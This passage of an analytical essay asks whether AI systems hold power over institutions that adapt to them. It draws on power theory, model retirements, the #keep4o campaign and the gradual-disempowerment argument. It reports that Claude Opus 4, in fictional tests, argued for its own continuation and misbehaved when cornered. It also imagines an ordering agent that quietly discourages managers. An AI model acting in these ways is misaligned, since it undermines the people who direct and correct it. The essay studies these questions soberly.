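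Lukes and Haglund also think that talk of luck takes inequality out of politics, because it makes the results of political choices look like something nobody decided. This is a fair warning about how people might hear the word, but the conclusion doesn't follow from Dowding's definitions, because people can have good reason to change an arrangement even if nobody is to blame for it.

Bosworth (2021), in *Power obsessed*, also makes this last point, but would still drop systematic luck from the theory. Bosworth imagines companies that intend to move abroad if a government raises corporate tax. They don't plan to tell the government, but it expects them to leave and keeps the tax where it is. On Dowding's definitions, the companies are systematically lucky. If the government had known nothing and the companies had simply informed it, they would have exercised social power, because information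 can change incentives. They would have gone from luck to governing "in a puff of definitional smoke", even though the two versions differ only in what the government already knew, and the companies have the same plans and money in both.

Dowding's approach could accommodate some of this. Ana's power stayed the same when her colleagues' preferences changed, because Barry defines power by what she could do across a range of situations. We could treat the government's knowledge the same way and say that the companies have power because they would get their way if they had to speak up. They would then be both lucky and powerful. But this concedes a good deal, since many of the capitalists Dowding calls lucky would also count as powerful.

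Bosworth's own solution is to measure how well different groups can make credible threats and offers, which requires a way of telling a threat from an honest statement of plans. He suspects that some inequality of this kind explains every case where a group is predictably lucky at others' expense. Mary Wollstonecraft noticed that many middle-class women in the late eighteenth century spoke against equal education and votes for women. On Bosworth's reading, a woman who spoke in favour of them risked never marrying, and unmarried women had few rights and often had to work as maids. Men could spend public money on their own sex without resistance from women, whether or not they had planned this. But women had no vote, so governments had little to fear from them and little reason to offer them anything. Bosworth accepts that the men may have been systematically lucky, but thinks this description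 leaves out what we most want to know.

The dispute between Barry and Dowding came down to whether power consists of resources. Barry had defended the view that capitalists have power over governments. Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, power and systematic luck*, and his main objection was that Barry refused to equate power with resources. Barry answered in the same journal issue that Dowding officially defines resources as the means of making other people better or worse off, but then concedes that people with such means don't always have the power that others attribute to them. A rich man who doesn't know whom to approach in government has money but lacks the ability to influence it. Dowding would count the missing knowledge as a further resource. Barry thought this obscured the matter and could not work in practice. He also called it ideology, in Marx's sense, to say that voters and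 consumers have power but capitalists do not.

*Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (Dowding 2021) responds to Bosworth and other commentators on a new edition of Dowding's book. Dowding again attributes powerlessness to collective action problems, and discusses how systematic luck bears on individual responsibility. He defends power as a simple notion that picks out different things in different contexts. As he has suggested since the first edition, critics who prefer another definition can label theirs with a subscript without affecting his analysis, which uses his own definition. This is a reasonable way to avoid arguments about a word, but it doesn't help an official decide whether to worry about a supplier that always gets its way. Bosworth's question about threats and offers might be more useful for that.

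### AI systems and weight limits

Only something that has wants can be lucky. Van den Brink and Steffen describe someone who would like to be rich but just lies on a beach, until a seagull drops a diamond in their lap. That person is lucky, but a rock would not have been if the diamond had landed on it instead. The benefits agency's system is like the rock. It stays in use and receives the kind of form it reads well, but it wants neither of these things, so on the narrow view it is neither powerful nor lucky.

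On this view, an AI system that institutions adapt to is a constraint on them, like a bridge's weight limit. A haulage firm with 20-tonne lorries will avoid a bridge that can bear only 18 tonnes, and may eventually buy smaller lorries. The bridge affects the firm's decisions every day, but we can explain all those decisions without supposing that the bridge has power over anyone.

The comparison is useful in practice because it directs the agency's attention to how much text the system can read, how many errors it would make and what it would cost to do better. It also lets us ask who is lucky. The provider is lucky if it wants to keep the contract, and so are claimants whose circumstances happen to fit the boxes, because they get their money sooner.

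The hospital's ordering agent, which kept finding ways to favour large suppliers, is harder to classify. If its tendency counts as a want, it gets what it wants when the managers stop proposing small firms. Dowding would call this luck unless the agent had deliberately given them a reason to stop. Its rejections wasted their time, but that could be a side effect. If the agent also asked for pointless paperwork whenever a manager named a small firm, and stopped once the managers gave up, that would be some evidence that it was discouraging them on purpose. The managers' silence fits either explanation, so they would need to start proposing small firms again to see how the agent responded.

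Even for the form reader, the comparison with a bridge leaves out the fact that people choose weight limits. Engineers design a bridge for a certain load, a council decides what it can afford, and somebody decides how far below the breaking point to set the limit on the sign. The benefits agency's constraint depends on decisions too. Misread claims cause a backlog only because the agency has a certain number of caseworkers and a target for how many claims each handles. With six more caseworkers, the team might have kept its blank page without any change to the software.

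Suppose the official who bought the system chose one that reads free text badly to discourage claimants from writing long letters and staff from inviting them. This would be social power by Dowding's own definition, exercised through a machine, and it could keep working after the official retired. If the official never thought about free text, the effect on letters was neither intended nor foreseen, and Wrong would not count it as power.

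Many real cases probably lie between these two. A director may learn that the system serves some claimants badly, regret it, and renew the contract because the alternatives cost more. She foresees the effect but doesn't intend it, so the case fails Wrong's definition, which requires both. It more easily meets Gilabert's, because she can determine whether the constraint continues. He describes social structures as formed by past actions and open to change by later ones, and the same is true of a procurement contract. The team can accurately call the system a constraint because they can't change it, but the word is misleading when the director uses it, because she can.

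Adapting to a constraint can also keep it in place. Lukes and Haglund cite the economist Brian Arthur's work on why a technology may persist once adopted. It may have been expensive to set up, its users get better at using it, it becomes more attractive as others adopt it, and people act in ways that make their expectations about it come true. If agencies stop proposing free text because their systems read it badly, the provider will receive few requests to improve this and may spend its money on something else. A council deciding whether to strengthen a bridge can count the lorries on the detour, but the benefits agency has nothing similar to count because nobody records the plans its teams drop.

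## The view that the power belongs to the people and firms behind the system

The benefits team kept its tick boxes because it expected errors, and it worried about errors only because of what people would do about them. The backlog would have brought late payments, angry claimants and awkward questions from the director. Some people would follow this chain to somebody who could have acted differently, and say that person has the power. They can agree with Friedrich that power takes at least two human beings, and with Lukes that whoever has it must be able to act otherwise. On this view the AI system is a means by which some people affect others, and we need to find out who those people are.

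An institution may anticipate the reactions of several parties at once. In the table below, "model" means the trained program at the core of an AI system.

| Who or what might react | What the institution expects | What the reaction depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | More errors on some inputs | What people feed into it |
| The provider | A higher price, a new restriction or the withdrawal of a model | The provider's costs and plans, and sometimes what its customers do |
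| Users | Complaints, cancelled subscriptions or lost votes | Whether they notice a change and mind it |
| Staff | Objections or discouraging advice | Whether their jobs or budgets depend on the system |
| The model itself | Attempts to prevent its own replacement, in fictional tests | How developers trained it and what information it has |

### Providers

Providers withdraw models routinely. Anthropic retired eight Claude models in 2026, mainly to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. It gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, was available until 30 November 2026, so an institution that designed its procedures around it had about fourteen months. In October 2026 Anthropic also removed some settings that developers had used to control how much an answer varies from one request to the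 next.

The institution may have no contract with the company that makes these decisions. Make, a workflow automation firm, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gave website owners a similar warning about plugins, which may run on an OpenAI model the owner did not choose.

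Sometimes a government causes the withdrawal. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Techdirt's scathing article *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) reported. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, also attributes the withdrawal of Fable 5 to the US government. Anthropic now lists both models as active, but to foresee the interruption, a customer would have had to consider officials as well as the company.

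Expecting a provider's decision differs from expecting a technical failure because the decision can depend on who the customer is and how badly it needs the system. If the benefits agency dismisses every caseworker who can read a letter, its form reader will misread letters as often as before, but the provider may charge more. The agency therefore has a reason to hide its dependence from the provider but not from the software. It can also argue with a provider, write limits into a contract, or complain to a regulator. Providers sometimes give way. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported one retreat in June 2026.

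Not all of a provider's decisions are reactions to its customers, though. Anthropic sets its retirement dates and could change them, but they don't depend on whether any one customer has prepared. Lord Grey, by contrast, feared how the Liberal public would react to his own policy. The nearest equivalent here would be an agency that avoids some use of a system because the provider might object, or that puts off asking for a discount because the provider might look more closely at the account. A list of retirements is good evidence that providers can burden the institutions that rely on them, but weak evidence of how often institutions hold back for fear of provoking a provider.

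### Users

The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, describe how a company's users can protect it from regulation without organising or even intending to. A few technology companies have become so large, and so much a part of daily life, that many voters rely on them. A politician considering a rule that would make one of these services worse expects those voters to be angry, and so may never propose it. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. Like the market punishment that Lindblom described, it is largely automatic and happens "in the minds of politicians", but politicians fear losing votes rather than investment, since nobody thinks that Google will stop developing its search engine because of an unfavourable regulation.

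Platform power requires people to both depend on the company and like it. Households depend on their electricity supplier but don't love it, so they are glad when the state keeps its prices down. People love Lego but could manage without it. Amazon has both advantages, according to Culpepper and Thelen, and its customers tend to side with the company against the regulator.

This protection can fail in several ways. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big internet companies. European users began to see the companies as working against them, and the European Union's draft privacy law became considerably stronger. In Denmark, taxi firms and unions turned an argument about Uber's convenience into one about tax evasion, which mattered to people who relied on a tax-funded welfare state. In New York, local politicians had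 little reason to fear Airbnb's customers, who were scattered around the world and couldn't vote for them.

Culpepper and Thelen admit that platform power was too new for them to test their ideas systematically. Most of their cases are open fights. Uber, for example, added a button to its app that let passengers send a protest to city officials. In a later example from Good Authority, Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. By Friedrich's reasoning, fights like these give politicians a reason to guess reactions more carefully next time. Evidence of bills abandoned at the drafting stage because of expected objections from users would be better, but it is much harder to find.

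Culpepper and Thelen were writing about platforms, not AI, but their argument applies fairly well to chatbots that people choose and use every day. It applies poorly to the benefits agency, because claimants may not know that the form reader exists and would be unlikely to protest to save it. If they depend on it without liking it, they are more like electricity customers, and a politician could gain popularity by regulating it.

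### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In the best-documented case of AI users forcing a reversal, OpenAI restored a model it had removed from ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company introduced GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users, with no transition period (Willison 2025). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back by default. VentureBeat reported that Altman also pledged to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

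But OpenAI kept to its date for the second removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of them were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and in other cities. Other companies' software could still use the model after the removal, but that access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters.

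Friedrich's rule depends on tracing the reversal to somebody. OpenAI traced this one to "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, connected it to lost customers as well as complaints. The company restored the model only for people who paid, which also suggests that it was responding to subscribers in particular.

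OpenAI then seems to have anticipated a protest and tried to reduce it in advance. It used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding ways to make the models friendlier, and cited these improvements as one reason it could now retire GPT-4o. The other reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among subscribers, the only users who could choose it. OpenAI seems to have judged correctly that it could withstand the reaction. Users had enough influence to delay the retirement by six months and change the products that followed, but they couldn't prevent it.

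*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of the protesters. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it, usually for work. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%). The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, so the percentages describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's customers.

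Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, looked at 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that such attachment makes later changes politically or commercially harder, and that providers may keep old models longer than is technically sensible to avoid a backlash. This is a claim about anticipated reactions, but a sample of users' posts can't test what providers decide. OpenAI's second removal also counts against a strong version of the claim. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,000 Reddit posts about several companies' models and found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1. That fits OpenAI's claim that it learned from the complaints, though the users who sounded happier may not have been the ones who complained.

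Users may not be the only cause of the reversal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If this happened, GPT-4o's manner helped to cause the protest that brought it back, though the model need not have wanted anything to have this effect. Someone who attributes power to people would add that OpenAI had trained the model, so the company was partly giving way to an attachment it had created.

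The case also doesn't fully match that of the benefits agency, because the party that backed down was the provider. It is good evidence that subscribers can influence the company that supplies a model, but weaker evidence about institutions that only use one. However, the people in Lai's sample who had built their work around GPT-4o were in a similar position to those institutions, on a small scale.

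The campaign has continued. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or to sell access as an add-on. In October one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. With them, anyone with suitable computers could run GPT-4o without OpenAI's help.

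### Staff

The reaction an institution anticipates may come from its own staff. The colleague who warned the benefits team about free text may have been right, but if they managed the software contract and would lose part of their budget if the agency bought something else, the team was relying on someone with a stake in the answer. Even without lying, a person who has spent three years making a system work may overestimate the trouble a change would cause.

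Staff can also protect a system without saying anything. A director who expects the technology department to object to a replacement may never ask what one would cost. This is an ordinary anticipated reaction between two groups of officials, and it could happen just as easily over a filing system. Other staff may have the opposite effect. Caseworkers who are good at reading letters would gain from the blank page, and a director might worry about their complaints instead.

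The agency could partly separate the staff's influence from the system's limits by asking an outsider to test the software on old letters. If the outsider found few errors, the colleague's warning would explain the dropped plan better than the system's limits would. If the errors were as bad as the colleague said, the team had a good reason to drop the plan, whoever gave the warning.

### A company that anticipates its own models

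OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in response to people who cared about the model, but Anthropic has changed some of its practices partly because of how models themselves behave when they face replacement. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when a scenario left it no other option, it misbehaved in ways that worried the company. Anthropic's other reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and, "most speculatively", that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

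Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences or to keep old models available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything at other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to keep some access to older models.

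In 2026, Anthropic went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to others on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company explained that many users and researchers were fond of the model. Opus 3 had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its "musings", so Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post its essays every week for at least three months. Anthropic didn't commit to do the same for other models, and the remaining retirements of 2026 went ahead.

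This case is closer to the Foreign Office case than the benefits agency case is. Grey expected people to object to a particular decision and try to stop it. Anthropic has also seen a model respond to the decision to replace it, and vary its methods depending on which were available. That flexibility made the hospital's ordering agent a plausible candidate for having a preference in Nagel's sense. If Opus 4's behaviour in tests reflects a similar tendency, and Anthropic keeps old weights partly because of it, the model's preference has affected company policy without the model doing anything outside a test.

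Anthropic's commitments are also a borderline case of influence "without threat or intent". They resemble Grey's silence in that no model had to put pressure on the company to obtain them. But Anthropic was guarding against behaviour aimed at preventing a model's retirement, some of which could amount to a threat. A government that changes a policy because it expects a strike has yielded to something more deliberate than a flood, even if the workers never meet to discuss striking. It is still disputed whether a model can intend anything in the way that strikers do, but Anthropic didn't have to settle this before taking precautions.

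The concessions made to models are weak evidence that models have influence. Anthropic described preserving weights as a small, low-cost step, and people often make small concessions for weak reasons. The interests of users and researchers might have been enough to justify it even if every model had reacted calmly to being replaced. The essays are easier to trace to a model, but Opus 3 requested them in answer to an interview question, so Anthropic was granting a request rather than anticipating a reaction.

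Unlike Grey, Anthropic can also change the party whose reaction it fears. Its commitments mention training models to relate to retirement more positively. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), an essay written for the research group Anima Labs, which had not reviewed it, presents evidence that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight objects to retirements and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. But if training can remove the aversion, whatever influence the models have depends on Anthropic choosing not to remove it. People who think the power belongs to firms can reasonably take this as support.

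### Accommodations that survive a change of people

People who hold this view have more trouble explaining accommodations that nobody in particular seems to cause. Suppose the benefits agency runs its own copy of the form reader, as the GPT-4o campaigners would like to do with their model, so no company can raise the price or withdraw it. The manager who looked after the old contract has retired, the new one has no stake in the software, and the claimants have never organised. The system still reads free text badly, so a team that wants to add a blank page still has a good reason to drop the idea.

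We could try the same exercise on real institutions. If an agency switches providers and soon afterwards relaxes a rule about how staff must word their notes, the rule probably existed because of the old provider's product or terms. If the rule stays the same through three providers, it more likely reflects something the products have in common, or a habit the agency never re-examined. Many kinds of automated system work better when information arrives in a regular form, so an institution that relies on any of them has some reason to supply it that way.

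Defenders of this view can reply that somebody still decides how many caseworkers to employ. That is true, but this reply assigns the power to the director, or to the legislators who set the agency's budget, and they had it before the agency bought any software. Defenders could also point to providers as a group, who choose which abilities to develop and might all neglect messy handwriting because few customers will pay for it. Providers may well have that power collectively, but the team dropped its plan because of what the software would do with the letters, not because it expected the industry to respond. The plan would have failed for the same reason even if every provider had gone out of business the week before.

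## The view that reliance changes institutions whether or not anyone holds power

Some writers think that looking for a power-holder is often a distraction. In their view, people can lose control of an institution because it comes to rely on machines, without anyone else gaining that control. If the benefits agency's tick boxes would remain under a new provider, manager and contract, learning who has power over the form may do little for the claimants who don't fit it.

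### Constraints with nobody to blame

Lukes speaks of power only where somebody could have acted otherwise. In her dialogue with Lukes, the political theorist Clarissa Hayward objects that this leaves out too much. She wants to criticise any social constraint on people's freedom that is "significant, inegalitarian, and remediable", whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

Her best example is the Federal Housing Administration, an American agency that began insuring home loans in the 1930s. Up to the early 1960s it insured the mortgages on nearly a third of the country's new housing, but less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. White families got the guarantee on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. In those years it was easy to say who had power over whom. The agency no longer discriminates, but many white families now own suburban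 houses whose value they want to protect. A homeowner who votes to keep flats out of the suburb may only be thinking about savings and taxes, yet the vote still helps keep poorer and black families out.

An official who could allow flats in a suburb has to expect protests from the residents. People who would move in if they could rent a flat have no vote there, so the official has much less reason to anticipate their reaction.

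Lukes could reply that today's housing pattern is a delayed effect of the power of officials who discriminated on purpose. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how to change the pattern now. Hayward points to legal scholars who question each municipality's right to decide its own land use, and whose proposals don't depend on identifying who is to blame.

The benefits agency's form seems to meet her conditions. The constraint is significant if claims that don't fit the form lead to late or wrong payments. It is unequal because it falls on people with unusual lives, and the agency could remedy it by hiring more caseworkers. The last condition needs care, though, because almost anything can be remedied if enough is given up elsewhere. If the extra caseworkers came from the team that investigates underpayments, the blank page would help one group of claimants but harm another.

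Hayward still uses the word "power" for such cases, because she counts institutionalised human actions among its sources. But her three conditions don't mention power, so people who reject her use of the word can still apply them. Lukes says that impersonal constraints don't have to be sources of power to deserve attention.

Hayward and Lukes differ more over responsibility. Their dialogue ends with a scene from *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is taking his home. The tractor driver blames the bank, and has heard that the bank takes its orders from the East. Lukes distrusts such excuses. Hayward borrows the philosopher Iris Young's idea that people who jointly keep a harmful arrangement going share a duty to change it, even if none of them is at fault. Lukes comes fairly close to this when he says that people who can remedy a constraint are responsible,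 and therefore powerful, even if they didn't cause it.

### Changing the goal to fit the tool

Reliance can also change what people in an institution want. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner defined "reverse adaptation" as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought that people in large technical systems often start with a tool and then choose goals that suit it.

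He gave the example of American college entrance exams. A computer scored them by reading pencil marks in squares, so they could not measure how well a student wrote. Many students spent most of their final school year practising what the exams did measure. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the exam did not require it.

Reverse adaptation differs from anticipation in that people's goals change, not only their behaviour. Imagine a teacher who thinks essays are important but sets multiple-choice exercises because her pupils need good marks in the exam. She is anticipating how they will be graded. A colleague sets the same exercises because he has come to believe that a good pupil is one who scores well, so his goal has changed to fit the exam. Someone watching both lessons could not tell the two teachers' goals apart.

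The benefits team is like the first teacher, since it still thinks claimants should be able to explain themselves. Reverse adaptation would occur if the agency came to see its purpose as sorting forms quickly, and regarded people who want to explain themselves as a nuisance. One way to tell would be to give the agency a system that reads free text well, make sure everyone knows it does, and wait. A team that had only been anticipating errors should return to its shelved plan, while one whose goals had changed would see no reason to.

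Anticipation may turn into reverse adaptation as staff leave. The people who dropped the plan remember wanting it, but their successors learn the job with tick boxes and may never consider an alternative. Reverse adaptation is then hard to detect, because a researcher would find nobody who felt thwarted. It is also easy to allege where it hasn't happened, because people sometimes change their goals for good reasons. For example, the agency might have learned from a survey that most claimants prefer boxes.

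Winner also described how large technical systems extend their control by dominating their markets, influencing their regulators, looking for new missions, encouraging the needs they serve, and publicising crises that justify their growth. After the moon landings, for example, NASA proposed a space shuttle and missions to other planets, and Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the team should not break up. But most of these patterns involve managers, lobbyists or advertisers acting on purpose, so they support the view that power belongs to people and firms at least as well as they support Winner's.

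Winner answered that it matters little who these people are, because any intelligent person in authority with accurate information about a society's technical systems would have to take roughly the same steps to keep them going. He pointed to Lenin, who hoped for a state that workers would run themselves, but in 1918 urged Soviet Russia to adopt the Taylor system, an American method of analysing and simplifying workers' movements. Lenin did this while calling the system a refined form of capitalist brutality.

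The example shows that two very different governments can want the same technique, but not that either had no choice, since both wanted industrial growth anyway. Winner suggested a possible test, seeing how much of the American federal budget or of consumer spending fitted his account rather than the usual one, but he did not carry it out.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by arguing that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have needed people to make them work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, even if it doesn't care about them.

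AI could weaken this need by doing the work instead. Even if each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, people could end up with very little influence over the institutions they live under. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and that it might eventually become irreversible.

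Suppose the benefits agency once had forty caseworkers who read letters. When the agency issued a harsh rule, some of them complained, some applied it leniently, and a few resigned. Managers learned to draft rules with this in mind. If software replaces most of the caseworkers, managers can stop worrying about what caseworkers will accept. The caseworkers have lost the influence they had through anticipated reactions, but the software hasn't gained it, because it has no objection to harsh rules. The managers may have gained some freedom, but perhaps not much if they answer to a budget office that now expects faster decisions.

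Only some of the steps in the argument depend on anticipation.

| Step | Does it depend on anticipation? |
| --- | --- |
| Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that let AI decide | No. They lose business whatever they expect |
| Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over | Yes, but they anticipate a technology's progress, not a response to their own conduct |
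| Governments get more revenue from AI profits and less from people's work | Partly. Officials have less reason to fear losing taxpayers' cooperation, but they also gain less from educating people |
| Governments with automated police and armies have less to fear from protest or disobedience | Yes. People's expected reactions no longer restrain them |
| Ideas that AI systems can easily copy and spread crowd out other ideas | No. This is a form of selection |
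| Companies use wealth from AI to influence laws and culture | Not necessarily. Open lobbying would be enough |

The step about protest comes closest to Friedrich's account. If machines could put down riots and carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, a ruler would have less reason to hold back, and this change could happen without any public event.

In the step about skills, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", expecting to rely on AI can partly cause that reliance. If a law firm expects AI to draft its contracts in five years, it may hire fewer trainees now. Five years later it will have fewer lawyers who can draft a contract, so it will need the software more and find it harder to stop using it, even if the software turns out worse than the firm expected.

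Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is that states living on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to citizens than states living on taxes. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how strong it is. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. People who have votes, courts and unions before an institution stops needing them may be able to keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could weaken those protections too, because it could take over work in all of them at once.

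They also warn that some remedies could make things worse. If AI takes most jobs and governments support people from the profits, citizens will depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not the work of any single agent. It suggests that much of the effort to manage the risk would have to focus on how society integrates AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

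In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this view leaves out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence, but hardly any that slows it. Jedlička expects people to notice the loss, form movements and fight over it. They may even react before the technology arrives, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. On this account, anticipation can work against AI as well as for it, and some of the most serious disruption may come from people preparing for an AI future they fear.

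The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and resist, but its main answer is that pressure from one part of society would spill over into the others. Neither it nor Jedlička estimates how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička describes the paper's historical comparisons as mainly heuristic. They give good reason to expect more than one future, but they don't show which is likely.

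### Losing the ability to change

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that the rule of law, universities and a free press depend on people who know their work, can challenge one another and accept responsibility for decisions. Institutions adapt through the relationships between these people. In their view, the design of AI systems erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from each other, which damages an institution's ability to correct itself.

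Relying on software could make the benefits agency less likely to notice problems with its rules, even if nobody there is anticipating a reaction. A caseworker who reads thirty letters a day may notice that several people have the same trouble with a housing rule, and mention it to a colleague who knows somebody in the policy team. If the software handles those claims, each claimant may get an acceptable answer without anyone noticing the shared problem.

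According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, the pair think AI usually does this harm while working exactly as intended rather than through misuse, and they include predictive tools and automated decisions as well as chatbots. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praised the essay but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because he thinks its criticisms apply to current approaches and not to every imaginable AI system. If Marcus is right, institutions might avoid the damage by using a better kind of AI. But if the trouble comes from no longer having people read the letters, a more accurate AI reader could make it worse, because the agency would have even less reason to employ human readers.

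Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that public trust in institutions had already been falling for years. Some institutions may therefore turn to AI because they are already short of money, staff or confidence, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions also seems too strong, because their argument is about what AI systems are built to do, and an institution can still keep two people on every difficult case or use the time it saves to talk with claimants. Their closing warning, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), leaves some room for this because it concerns what will happen "without rules".

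### The case for ordinary investment

A sceptic might see these changes as organisations learning to use a good tool. Many early electric factories kept the layout of steam-powered ones, with one large motor turning the shafts that drove every machine. Owners gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. This often required a new building, and the change took decades. The factories became more dependent on electricity, but their owners had good reason to accept that because they gained more than they put in.

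The same may be true of the benefits agency. If tick boxes let it pay most people in two days rather than three weeks, keeping them may be the right decision, even though some claimants would do better with a blank page. Counting the plans an agency drops but not what it gains makes any investment look like a loss of control. The exit cost can mislead in the same way, because giving up electricity would also be ruinous, and few people see that as a reason to regret adopting it.

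Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a wider framework for this reading in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but were still tools, and they reject treating AI as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If so, institutions have time to try a system in one office, see what goes wrong and stop. Jedlička also expects some paths to reverse.

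Kapoor and colleagues also think that institutions sometimes adapt too little. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, rather than accept the delay as some people do. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. An institution that refuses to change its rules for a useful system may harm the people it serves.

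This is a strong case, and it probably describes much of what institutions do. But a change can be slow without anyone having chosen it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, in which each decision looks sensible. The law firm saves money every year by hiring fewer trainees, and may discover what it has lost only when it wants to stop using the software. Kapoor and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They think institutions need serious reform, regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and agree with Kulveit and colleagues that making individual AI systems behave well is not enough.

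A good investment can also be unfair. The claimants who get their money in two days don't compensate those who wait for months, so Hayward could accept the agency's calculations and still object to the form. Reverse adaptation is a further problem because it changes the standard for judging the investment. If the agency used to measure whether people received the right amount and now measures how many forms it sorts in an hour, the software will look excellent partly because the agency has started to value what the software does well.

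### Observations that could separate the readings

All these writers expect institutions to change their data and work to suit AI, so finding such changes doesn't show which of them is right. It would help more to know what an institution wanted before it bought a system. If the benefits agency had written down its aims then, a researcher could judge the software against them five years later. Good results would support the investment reading. Poor results would suggest reverse adaptation if the agency was satisfied anyway, unless it could explain why it had changed its mind.

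Comparing agencies could test Winner's claim that it matters little who is in charge. Suppose twelve agencies use the same form reader, and six get new directors who care strongly about unusual claims. If the new directors add blank pages to the forms and hire people to read them, the old arrangement resulted more from priorities than from the software. If they plan to do this but give up within a year, Winner's account is more plausible, though a tight budget could also make them give up.

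*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That would show how much companies rely on AI, but people might still control the decisions that matter most to them. A more direct test of the paper's argument would be whether caseworkers lose their say over holidays, safety and the treatment of claimants once the agency no longer needs them to sort claims. If they keep it because of a strong union or legal protection, being needed was less important than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

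Reversals are harder to interpret. If very few institutions give up their AI systems, they could be pleased with them or no longer able to manage without them. Researchers would need to find institutions that are dissatisfied with their systems and see how many give them up. Doing so should be much easier for a dissatisfied agency that still has twenty people who can read letters themselves than for one that has two.

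## Whether institutions reshape data and work to suit AI systems

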